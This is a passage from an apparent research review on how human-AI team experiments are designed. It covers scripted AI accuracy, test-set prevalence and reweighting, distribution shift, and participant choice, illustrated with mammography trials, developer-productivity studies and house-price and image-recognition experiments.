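Scripted accuracies tend to be well below those of the AI systems that organisations would deploy. In the trauma study, the experimenters chose 75% because they needed enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance but didn't want participants to distrust the system. Earlier studies had used the same figure.

Researchers set the AI's accuracy by hand so that participants see enough errors in a short experiment. Over 30 items, an AI that is right 98% of the time makes 0.6 errors on average, and more than half of participants would see none. Showing each person five errors would take about 250 items, compared with 20 if the AI were 75% accurate.

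But someone who sees the AI make a mistake on one item in four has good reason to keep checking. Automation researchers have long held that people cope worse with failures when a system rarely fails. If so, an experiment with a 75% accurate AI will overestimate $D$, the team's accuracy on items the AI gets wrong, for an AI that is 98% accurate. An experiment in which the AI makes very few errors may reproduce the complacency, but each participant sees only one or two of those errors, so the estimate of $D$ depends heavily on which items they fall on.

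Engineers have also looked for the lowest reliability at which automation is still worth having. A 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon put it at about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, estimated it again for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was considering wider use of a system that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. They related each system's reliability to its effect on performance, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The estimated effect reached zero at 65% reliability, with an interval from 39% to 72%.

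The 65% or 70% threshold is where augmentation begins, because both analyses compared people using automation with people working alone. This differs from break-even accuracy and doesn't show whether the team beats the automation. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit displays, summarises earlier work as showing that people with highly reliable automation do better than they would alone but worse than if they had depended on it completely, which is augmentation without complementarity. According to the same summary, people may keep depending on automation even when its reliability falls below about 75% and they would do better to ignore it.

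The threshold also has weaker support than its frequent use suggests. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from automation, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover.

Their data also show that aids with the same overall accuracy can affect performance very differently. In one flight experiment, two aids were both 60% reliable. One caught every event but also raised an alarm on 80% of the non-events, and it greatly harmed both measures of performance (effects of -2.2 and -2.4 standard deviations). The other missed 80% of the events but never raised a false alarm, and its effects were -1.0 and +0.4. In a different study, signals were so rare that an aid was 95% reliable despite catching only 40% of them. An experimenter who sets the overall accuracy still has to choose the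 balance between misses and false alarms, and that choice can matter more than the accuracy itself.

People may also use advice poorly even when it is highly reliable. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports on a yes-or-no detection task with an aid that would be right about 93% of the time if it had no bias towards either answer. The aid also showed how certain it was. But people working with the aid did little better than predicted by the least efficient ways of combining two judgements, and they combined information less efficiently than pairs of people did. The participants seem to have relied on the aid too little, the opposite of complacency. Experimenters therefore can't assume that raising an aid's scripted accuracy will make participants defer to it as much as people would defer to a good model in real use.

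### Several levels of accuracy

An experiment that scripts the AI's accuracy at a single level can't show how its result depends on that level. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) varied the accuracy of real models in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. They trained an image-recognition network to three levels of accuracy, one below human accuracy, one near it and one above it. Each of 132 online workers classified the same 256 distorted photographs, 192 of them with advice from one of the three networks, and learned the correct answer after each photograph.

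People were more accurate with advice from any of the networks than without it, and this augmentation grew with the network's accuracy. But they clearly outperformed only the weakest network. With the other two, they scored close to what the network scored alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern across very different studies, whereas here the task and the images stayed the same.

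The participants scored almost as well as if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the network had it. This is unusually good, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer several reasons. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, and the participants had to rate their confidence in each answer and could learn the network's weaknesses from the feedback. The result therefore doesn't show that people can cope with an AI of any accuracy on an unfamiliar task.

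In a follow-up with 135 workers, *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), the same researchers showed the network's confidence to about half of the participants. The effect depended on the network:

| Network | Odds of a correct final answer when confidence was shown | Odds of changing the first answer when confidence was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Below human accuracy | 23% lower | 56% higher |
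| Near human accuracy | No significant change | 41% higher |
| Above human accuracy | 14% higher | 30% lower |

Results from the best network alone would have supported showing people its confidence, while results from the worst alone would have been a reason not to. Accuracy may not explain this difference, because the weakest network's confidence was also the least well calibrated and may have misled people. Training changed accuracy and calibration together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

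### Confidence and explanations that don't fit the errors

An experimenter could separate accuracy from calibration by scripting two AIs with the same answers but different confidence. Realistic confidence values are hard to choose, however. Confidence assigned at random would have a sensitivity of 0.5 and be no help, while confidence that was lower on every wrong answer than on any right one would reveal all the errors. A real model usually falls between these extremes, and the values the experimenter chooses can determine whether the team achieves complementarity.

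The design students in the kitchen study gave right answers significantly higher confidence than wrong ones. Jansen and Colombo see this as unrealistic because a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong. That is true of individual answers, but a good model's confidence is still higher on average when it is right. It was therefore reasonable for the students to give right answers higher confidence, but they didn't base the size of the difference on any real system. Some of them also expected the AI to detect its own mistakes and identify their type, which would make its errors far easier to correct.

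Explanations are even harder to script. A real model can give a bad reason for a right answer or a persuasive one for a wrong answer, and an experimenter who writes the reasons by hand controls how easily people can spot the flaws in them. It is uncertain how much this matters. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 3%, 76% and 97%, and varied how faithfully the explanations reflected each classifier's reasoning. Accuracy influenced trust more than faithfulness did. But these accuracies are so far apart that they would probably outweigh most other influences, and measuring trust does not show whether people catch errors.

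For an experiment on complementarity, it is safer to record a working model's answers, confidence and explanations on a large set of items, then build each participant's session from those records. The experimenter can still give everyone the same number of errors, and those errors overlap with human mistakes as much as the model's actually do on the chosen items. Writing the answers by hand makes most sense when the experiment needs a combination that no available model provides, such as two AIs that make identical errors but differ in calibration. The experimenter should then report how often unaided people got the AI's wrong items right, because that share shows how much of the team's success depended on which items the experimenter made the AI get wrong.

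## Drawing the items

The designer must choose which items people and the AI will judge, whether the AI's answers come from a script or a working model. Few experiments sample directly from the deployment mix, the distribution of items that a team would meet in real use.

### Why test sets differ from the deployment mix

Researchers usually add positive cases to the test set, a practice known as enrichment, and the most common reason is statistical power. In North American breast screening, three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. A random sample with 50 cancers would therefore need mammograms from roughly 14,000 women, and every radiologist in the experiment would have to read them all. Many researchers make half of the test set positive. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*,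 an experiment with 90 chest X-rays, describes enrichment as a practical necessity that it shares with other reader studies.

Some researchers enrich their sets with the AI's mistakes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a set of 60 mammograms that included 14 false negatives and 14 false positives. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Such cases are rare in practice. If 1% of women have cancer and the AI finds 90% of those cancers, it misses one cancer in every 1,000 examinations. A 32-point loss on such cases means radiologists miss one more cancer in about 3,000 examinations. A full account would have to weigh that loss against the cancers the AI helps to find.

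Researchers also remove items, often for good reasons. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. Their face-recognition model returned an error on two of the 200 pairs, so they dropped both and reported 92.9% accuracy on the rest. At a passport gate, an officer would have to judge such pairs without the model's help. Half of the study's pairs showed two different people, whereas nearly all travellers present their own passport.

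Court data are missing cases in a similar way. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, asked people to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. The study could include only defendants whom judges had released, because nobody knows what the others would have done. To protect privacy, it also included only defendants whose recorded features matched those of at least two others. Judges also have to decide about unusual defendants and about people whom an earlier judge would have detained.

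Finally, the items may come from a different place or time than the one where the AI is used. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it and found an AUC of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An experiment on the developer's own data could have given the model a much stronger baseline than it had in those hospitals.

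### How prevalence changes the winner

Prevalence is the share of items that belong to the class people are looking for, such as mammograms that show cancer. Sensitivity is the share of those items that a reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of the remaining items that the reader correctly clears. (This sensitivity differs from the confidence sensitivity discussed earlier.) With prevalence $p$,

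$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times \text{specificity}$$

The table applies this to a made-up human, AI and team.

| | Human | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy at 50% prevalence | 0.850 | 0.875 | 0.900 |
| Accuracy at 1% prevalence | 0.899 | 0.851 | 0.880 |

The team is more accurate than either member at 50% prevalence but less accurate than the human alone at 1%, although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged for all three. At 1%, almost every item is negative, so accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity, which is highest for the human. At prevalence $p$, the team's accuracy minus the human's is $0.14p - 0.02$, which is positive only when prevalence is above about 14%. The better member also changes with prevalence, because the AI is more accurate than the human only above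 33%.

But this result is a poor reason to stop using the AI. Among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the human finds 80 cancers and raises 990 false alarms, while the team finds 92 and raises 1,188. The human scores higher on accuracy because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. The team is the better choice if finding one more cancer is worth more than 16.5 extra false alarms. Someone who declared every mammogram clear would find no cancers but would be 99% accurate, which is higher than the human, the AI or the team.

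Some researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't change with prevalence if both rates stay the same. It equals the accuracy those rates would give at 50% prevalence, so at 1% prevalence a missed cancer lowers it 99 times as much as a false alarm. A clinic may weigh these errors differently. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for the human, the AI and the team lets readers apply their own weights.

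### People search differently when targets are rare

The calculation above assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes. That is a reasonable starting point for an AI with a fixed threshold, provided that the positive and negative cases are typical, but it is doubtful for people. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, summarise a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a tool among overlapping objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and up to 30% when 1% did.

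This low-prevalence effect has two main explanations. People become less willing to say that a target is present, and they stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. The first change, called a criterion shift, lowers sensitivity (the share of targets people detect) but should also reduce false alarms. Earlier experiments that Kunar and colleagues review found that people's underlying ability to tell targets from other items did not change.

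Kunar and colleagues then tested whether a computer aid would help. They pasted images of a cancer onto normal mammograms and taught 24 volunteers to recognise it. A red box simulating the aid's prompt surrounded 60 of the 100 cancers in each condition, appeared in the wrong place on 20 of the images with cancer, and was absent from the other 20. At 2% prevalence, each volunteer had to judge 5,000 images over five sessions to see those 100 cancers.

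| Prompt on images with a cancer | Cancers missed at 50% prevalence | Cancers missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

The last two rows cover the aid's failures and show that $D$, the team's accuracy where the AI is wrong, depends on prevalence. When cancers were common, volunteers found 98% of the ones the aid missed, but only 80% when cancers were rare. An experimenter who measured $D$ in the balanced condition and then reweighted the results to 2% prevalence would have overestimated $D$ by 18 points.

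The size of the effect depends on the task. When volunteers searched for several kinds of mass instead of one, Kunar and colleagues found a low-prevalence effect only without the aid. Those volunteers also raised false alarms on 27% to 47% of the images that contained no mass, so they had hardly become reluctant to report one. The timing of the prompts matters too. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people missed fewer targets overall, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched the image before seeing the prompts.

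Prevalence seems to affect radiologists as well as volunteers with a few minutes' practice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months, which raised prevalence there from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%. The mammograms carried marks from computer-aided detection, so the results are for assisted readers.

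The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The false positive rate was lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Reweighting the laboratory rates to 1% prevalence would predict 88% sensitivity and 73% accuracy, which overestimates the clinical sensitivity of 70% and underestimates the clinical accuracy of 80%.

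The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that lower motivation should have made them miss more cancers there, not fewer. That is reasonable, but other differences between a three-hour test session and normal work could also have affected the result.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. They had performed significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. Evans and colleagues also cite a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which changing the prevalence left the AUC unchanged, though a later analysis of the same data found a change in confidence ratings consistent with a criterion shift. It is therefore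 unclear whether a typical laboratory test makes radiologists look better or worse overall. But both comparisons with the clinic show that radiologists can perform differently on the same images in the two settings, so reweighted laboratory results are unreliable as forecasts.

This affects the accuracy gap between people and AI, and therefore the bar for complementarity. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of AI on mammograms. In reader studies of digital mammography, AI outperformed people, with a pooled AUC of 0.87 against 0.81. The two performed similarly when researchers compared AI with radiologists' original readings of consecutive screening patients. The comparisons differ in more than the mix of cases, but an AI's lead in the laboratory may shrink or disappear in the clinic.

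Telling participants that targets will be rare can produce the low-prevalence effect even when the actual prevalence stays the same, according to research reviewed in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) analysed experiments on recognising abnormal blood cells and found that individuals' prevalence bias can carry over to a crowd's judgement, so pooling several people's answers doesn't necessarily remove it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier work in which the bias reversed, with people becoming more willing to report a target when targets were rare, depending on whether they received feedback.

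### Breast screening at natural prevalence

The most direct solution is to run the experiment on the same mix of cases that occurs in deployment. The Swedish MASAI trial did this by randomly assigning 105,934 women in a public screening programme to AI-supported or standard reading. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI arm, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

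*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
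|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but it met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not substantially worse. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

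Almost none of this would have shown up in accuracy. The published rates imply about 98.4% accuracy with AI support and 98.3% without, a difference of about 0.02 percentage points before rounding. Declaring every woman healthy would have been over 99% accurate.

The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. Screen-detected and interval cancers together total about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 6.8 in the standard arm, though random assignment should have made the true rates nearly equal. Some of the extra cancers in the AI arm may have undetected counterparts in the standard arm, in which case the standard arm's sensitivity of 73.8% is too high. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

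MASAI is strong evidence of augmentation under real conditions, with a demanding human baseline of two radiologists. It can't show complementarity because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. The trial also tested the AI's marks and the sorting of women by risk together, so it can't separate their effects. Sorting changes the prevalence of cancer in each group of mammograms, which may itself change how radiologists read them.

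*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two other screening studies, neither randomised, in which AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%. These increases are smaller than MASAI's 29%, and each study is weaker evidence than MASAI, but together they make it less likely that the benefit is limited to one Swedish programme.

### Familiar and shifted data

Even at the right prevalence, the test items may resemble the AI's training data more closely than later cases will. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train the model on one part and test the team on the other. Liu and colleagues argued that this inflates the AI's performance and leaves people little to contribute. They trained simple models on defendants aged about 25 and over, then tested them on defendants both within and below that age range. For a third task, guessing a person's profession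 from a biography, they trained the model on longer biographies and tested it on both longer and shorter ones.

Each participant judged ten familiar items and ten shifted ones. Each task had 1,296 participants, divided among six conditions with different kinds of help. The table shows the accuracy of people without help and of the AI.

| Task | People, familiar items | AI, familiar items | People, shifted items | AI, shifted items |
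|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending within two years | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Guessing a profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The shift removed most of the AI's lead on the two court tasks and more than half of it on the biographies. People also did worse on the younger defendants, so these cases may be harder to predict regardless of the training data. On the shorter biographies, people did better while the AI did worse, which better fits the idea of complementary strengths.

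Teams still failed to achieve complementarity. On familiar items, they did significantly worse than the AI in every condition. On shifted items, where the AI was weaker, the gap was smaller in nearly all conditions. A few groups on the court tasks scored slightly above the AI, but none of those gains was statistically significant. Testing on familiar data may therefore make teams look worse relative to their AI than they would in a changed setting.

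People also used the advice differently. On the court tasks, participants agreed with the AI less often when the defendants were young, and in particular were less likely to agree with its mistakes. On the biographies, they agreed with it more often on the shifted items. Results from familiar items would therefore have given the wrong $C$ and $D$ for shifted ones, in a direction that depended on the task.

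Liu and colleagues chose the age and length limits to make the AI's accuracy fall as much as possible, picked the most extreme of five random samples, and balanced the classes. These choices suit an experiment on whether a shift can matter, but the size of the fall is not an estimate of the fall in a real court. The even mix of familiar and shifted items is not an estimate of a court's mix either. On the first task, the AI led people by 3.3 points in that mix, but its lead would be 6.7 points if only a tenth of defendants were young.

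### Tasks that participants hold back

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the items. Letting participants bring their own work should make a study more realistic, but they may leave some of it out. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers.

METR's experiment began in August 2025 and collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers. The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. In a survey, 30% to 50% of them said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, and METR thinks cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour made this worse.

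On the tasks that entered the study, developers from METR's earlier experiment took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks these figures are probably a lower bound on the benefit, because the missing tasks are those that developers expected AI to help with most. Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the submitted tasks but can't make those tasks representative. The comparison was also less fair than intended because some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI.

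METR's experiment measured time and had no AI-alone arm, so it tests augmentation. A study of complementarity also compares the team with the AI alone, and withheld tasks could bias the two comparisons in opposite directions. If people hold back work that an AI can do almost unaided, the study will understate how much AI helps them. It may also understate the AI's accuracy, which would make it easier for the team to beat the AI on the remaining work.

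### Reweighting by group

When a test set includes every important kind of item but in the wrong proportions, researchers can partly correct the result by reweighting it:

1. Divide the items into groups that are likely to affect accuracy, such as positive and negative cases, and record the results of the human, the AI and the team in each group.
2. Find out what share of real cases belongs to each group, using records from the place where the team would work.
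3. Multiply each group's accuracy by its share and add up the results, separately for the human, the AI and the team. Then compare the team with whichever member is now better.
4. Repeat the calculation for the full range of plausible shares and report the range of results.

The face-matching study shows why results for each group matter. The model made 11 errors on about 100 pairs of Arab faces and three on about 100 pairs from a Glasgow database, so its accuracy was about 89% on the first group and 97% on the second. The overall accuracy of 92.9% holds only where the two groups are equally common.

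Suppose an experiment with all three arms uses test items that are half routine and half difficult, while between 80% and 95% of real cases are routine.

| | Human | AI | Team | Team against the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine items | 90% | 97% | 95% | -2.0 points |
| Difficult items | 70% | 60% | 76% | +6.0 points |
| Test set (50% routine) | 80.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% | +5.5 points |
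| Real use, 80% routine | 86.0% | 89.6% | 91.2% | +1.6 points |
| Real use, 95% routine | 89.0% | 95.2% | 94.1% | -1.1 points |

The human does better than the AI on the test set but worse in real use, so someone who reweighted only the team's score and kept the old baseline of 80% would wrongly report a large gain. The correct result is a range from -1.1 to +1.6 points, which means the organisation can't tell whether there is complementarity until it knows its own mix of cases better. The group results also suggest giving the AI the routine cases and the team the difficult ones, if staff can tell them apart in advance.

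Reweighting usually makes estimates less precise. Suppose the team in the prevalence example judges 100 positive and 100 negative items once each. Its accuracy on that balanced set has a standard error of about 2.1 points. After reweighting to 1% prevalence, the result depends almost entirely on the 100 negative items, and the standard error rises to about 3.2 points. That is larger than the two-point difference between the team and the human at that prevalence.

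Reweighting can't recover results for a group with no items in the sample, so any figure for that group has to be an assumption. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reweighted the developers' results by type of task and developer, and got a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% overall. It used values that favoured high speedups to explore how much selection could matter, so the 20% is a hypothetical scenario. A range is more informative here too. If the withheld tasks make up a fifth of developers' working hours, and AI could save anything from none to 90% of the time on them, a 4% saving on the remaining work implies an overall saving of 3% to 21%.

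Reweighting also assumes that the tested items in each group resemble the real ones. The cancers in a test set may be larger or clearer than those in a clinic, and weighting cancers by their real share would not correct for that. Using finer groups helps only if the researchers know which differences matter and have enough items to measure performance in each group.

The hardest assumption to defend is that people would behave the same way in the new mix. A radiologist who expects cancer in every second mammogram may read them differently from one who expects it in every 200th, and reweighting can't correct for that. Testing that assumption requires at least some data collected under realistic conditions. Evans and colleagues inserted cases with known answers into ordinary work, and they suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to monitor how many cancers their radiologists miss. Researchers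 could use the same method to check a reweighted estimate, though collecting enough cases would take many months.

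## Choosing the participants and what they know

Once the items are fixed, the gap between human and AI accuracy depends on who the participants are. Researchers who recruit crowdworkers instead of doctors or judges therefore set a different human baseline, which can create or hide complementarity.

### How the choice of people moves the result

Suppose professionals get 90% of items right on a specialist task and crowdworkers get 60%. Both groups adopt the AI's answer on 40% of the items that only the AI gets right, and abandon their own answer on 10% of the items that only they get right. As in earlier examples, human and AI errors are independent, and the final answer is wrong whenever both are wrong.

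| AI accuracy | Participants | Team accuracy | Against the human alone | Against the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Crowdworkers | 71.6% | +11.6 points | -8.4 points |
| 80% | Professionals | 91.4% | +1.4 points | +1.4 points |
| 60% | Crowdworkers | 67.2% | +7.2 points | +7.2 points |
| 60% | Professionals | 88.8% | -1.2 points | -1.2 points |

With the stronger AI, an experiment on crowdworkers would not show the complementarity that professionals achieve and would overstate augmentation about eightfold. With the weaker AI, the crowdworkers happen to be as accurate as the AI and show a sizable gain, while the professionals would do better alone. The professionals have far more to lose from using the weaker AI because they are right where it is wrong on 36% of the items, and the reverse is true on only 6%.

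Professionals may well be harder to mislead than this. If they gave up 5% of those correct answers instead of 10%, they would gain 0.6 points from the weaker AI. Researchers would need to test professionals to find out which figure is right.

Crowdworkers are better stand-ins for the eventual users on common-sense tasks. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* separates "emulation" tasks, where the correct answer comes from human judgement (does this picture show a train?), from "discovery" tasks, where it comes from events outside anyone's judgement (will this defendant reoffend?). Most people can recognise a train, so an online sample should resemble the eventual users on that kind of emulation task. However, according to the survey, any improvement from AI may only come from correcting mistakes that crowdworkers made because they weren't paying attention.

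On discovery tasks, the size of the professional advantage is harder to guess, so the professionals' accuracy has to be measured. Untrained people score close to chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, but experts may not do much better, because they often can't observe the truth either. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment, for example, can't look up the right answer.

### Why lay samples are so common

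Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 reliance experiments used lay people or crowdworkers. The average experiment had about 309 participants, and roughly 45% of the experiments set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half of the papers acknowledged the limitation. The older survey, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, covered more than 100 papers and found the same mismatch. Most studies were set in areas such as justice, medicine and finance, but few tested experts.

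Convenience explains much of this. According to the same survey, many studies ask people to predict reoffending because two datasets of criminal records are easy to get, while few study hiring because suitable data are scarce. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, surveyed 127 papers and found that the reasons given for choosing a task were often thin. One task was chosen because the field had plenty of datasets, another because earlier studies had used it.

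Cost also affects the choice of participants. In two experiments described below, online participants received £5 for judging the prices of 15 houses, or about 33 pence a house, while the researchers working with radiologists paid between $7.50 and $13 per patient, so one radiologist assessing 60 patients costs $450 to $780.

### The stylised task

Lay participants also need a task they can learn in a few minutes. Typically they read a short text or a row of features and answer with one click, and their answers affect no one. In one popular task, participants see a person's census profile and predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold that *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* calls outdated and somewhat arbitrary.

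Salimzadeh and colleagues rated such tasks by how many pieces of information they involve, how many steps they take, and whether either number changes during the task. Most involved a low or medium number of pieces of information. The highly complex ones tended to be real-world problems that carried higher risks and required expertise.

A stylised task usually gives the human and the AI exactly the same information. A loan officer could phone the applicant and a judge could question the defendant, but a participant who sees only a row of features can do neither. Such a task therefore removes differences in information, one of the two sources of complementarity that Hemmer and colleagues identified. If professionals have extra information at work, the experiment probably underestimates what they could add.

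The bias isn't certain to be in that direction, because extra information also takes effort to use. Salimzadeh and colleagues cite one experiment in which people struggled to detect a model's errors when shown more features, and another in which human-AI teams did worse as the number of features rose.

### Giving people a photograph that the AI lacks

Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of extra information directly. Their AI predicted the listing prices of houses from the street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and they trained it on 80% of a set of 15,474 houses. The average price was about $703,000.

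The researchers recruited 120 people online and kept 101 after removing those who entered impossible prices or were outliers. Each person estimated the prices of 15 houses. They first gave their own estimate for a house, then saw the AI's estimate with a range showing its uncertainty, and adjusted the AI's estimate to give the team's answer. One group of 53 people saw only the features the AI used, while the other 48 also saw a photograph of the house.

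| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Team's advantage over the AI | $2,985 | $15,071 |
| Room for gain | $42,995 | $61,970 |

The room for gain is how much the AI's average error would fall if someone always picked the closer of the two estimates. Only the group with photographs significantly outperformed the AI, so an experimenter who left out the photographs would have reported no complementarity.

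The photograph increased the room for improvement by 44% and helped people achieve more of it. On houses where their own estimate was closer than the AI's, people without photographs captured 34% of the possible improvement, and people with photographs captured 45%. Both groups lost about $12,000 of this improvement on other houses, mainly because the AI's estimates were usually better and people moved away from some of them. Knowing more than the AI didn't lead people to dismiss its advice, which Hemmer and colleagues had thought might happen.

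Part of the effect came from a smaller accuracy gap. The photograph cut people's own error by about $51,000, which reduced the AI's lead from $88,000 to $37,000. The experiment can't separate the benefit of being closer to the AI in accuracy from the benefit of having different information.

The AI lacked the photograph because the researchers withheld it, although every house in the dataset had one. That is a sensible way to test whether private information can produce complementarity. But an estate agency could give the photographs to a model that reads images, and the human advantage might then disappear. The result is a better guide to work where only the person can get the extra information, such as what an appraiser smells in the basement.

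The statistical test also treats the AI's error on these 15 houses as fixed, so it shows that other people would probably beat this AI on the same houses, but not that they would beat it on others. The participants were members of the public, so professional appraisers might have started much closer to the AI, or ahead of it.

### Two AIs with equal accuracy and different abilities

In the second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people and AI saw the same distorted photographs and differed only in their abilities. They had to name the object in each photograph, which came from the noisy-image data of Steyvers and colleagues. The experiment used two AIs. One was an ordinary image-recognition network. For the other, the researchers added a person's answer to each training image, which pushed the network to correctly identify the images that people find hard.

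This second AI was worse overall, with an error rate of 33.75% on the full test set, compared with 26.66% for the ordinary one. The researchers then chose 15 images so that each AI got exactly four wrong, but the two AIs erred on different images. They recruited 170 people online, and 144 passed the attention checks. Of these, 76 worked with the ordinary AI and 68 with the complementary one. Participants always answered before they saw the AI's advice.

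| | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Team | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| Room for gain | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Share of the room captured, before losses on other images | 58% | 89% |

Both teams achieved complementarity, but one beat its AI by 1.9 points and the other by 12.1, although the images and the two standalone accuracies were the same. The published averages imply that people's errors correlated at about 0.61 with the ordinary AI's errors and at about -0.30 with the complementary AI's. People working alone were right on 24% of the images that the ordinary AI got wrong and 93% of those that the complementary AI got wrong.

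Both correlations are far from the moderate ones usual between people and working models, so on these images the ordinary AI was a less useful partner than a typical model would be, and the complementary AI was far more useful. The contrast shows clearly that the overlap of errors matters. It is little evidence of how much an organisation would gain by training an AI this way, because the training reduced accuracy by seven points and the choice of images hid that loss. The AI also made only four errors in each condition.

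People made good use of the complementary AI even though it failed on pictures they found easy. But they were recognising everyday objects, so they could see when the AI was wrong, which a novice looking at a chest X-ray couldn't do.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Recruiting professionals and giving them realistic information may not solve these problems. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did both with 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. They examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford, on a screen resembling the one they normally use.

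In the experiment, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and had no access to the histories. A patient's history matters for diagnosis. For example, a persistent cough makes a shadow on the lung more likely to be pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

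Radiologists are too expensive to divide into four large groups, so each one worked under several conditions:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition.
- 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier advice.
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

For each abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covered two broad types of abnormality. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

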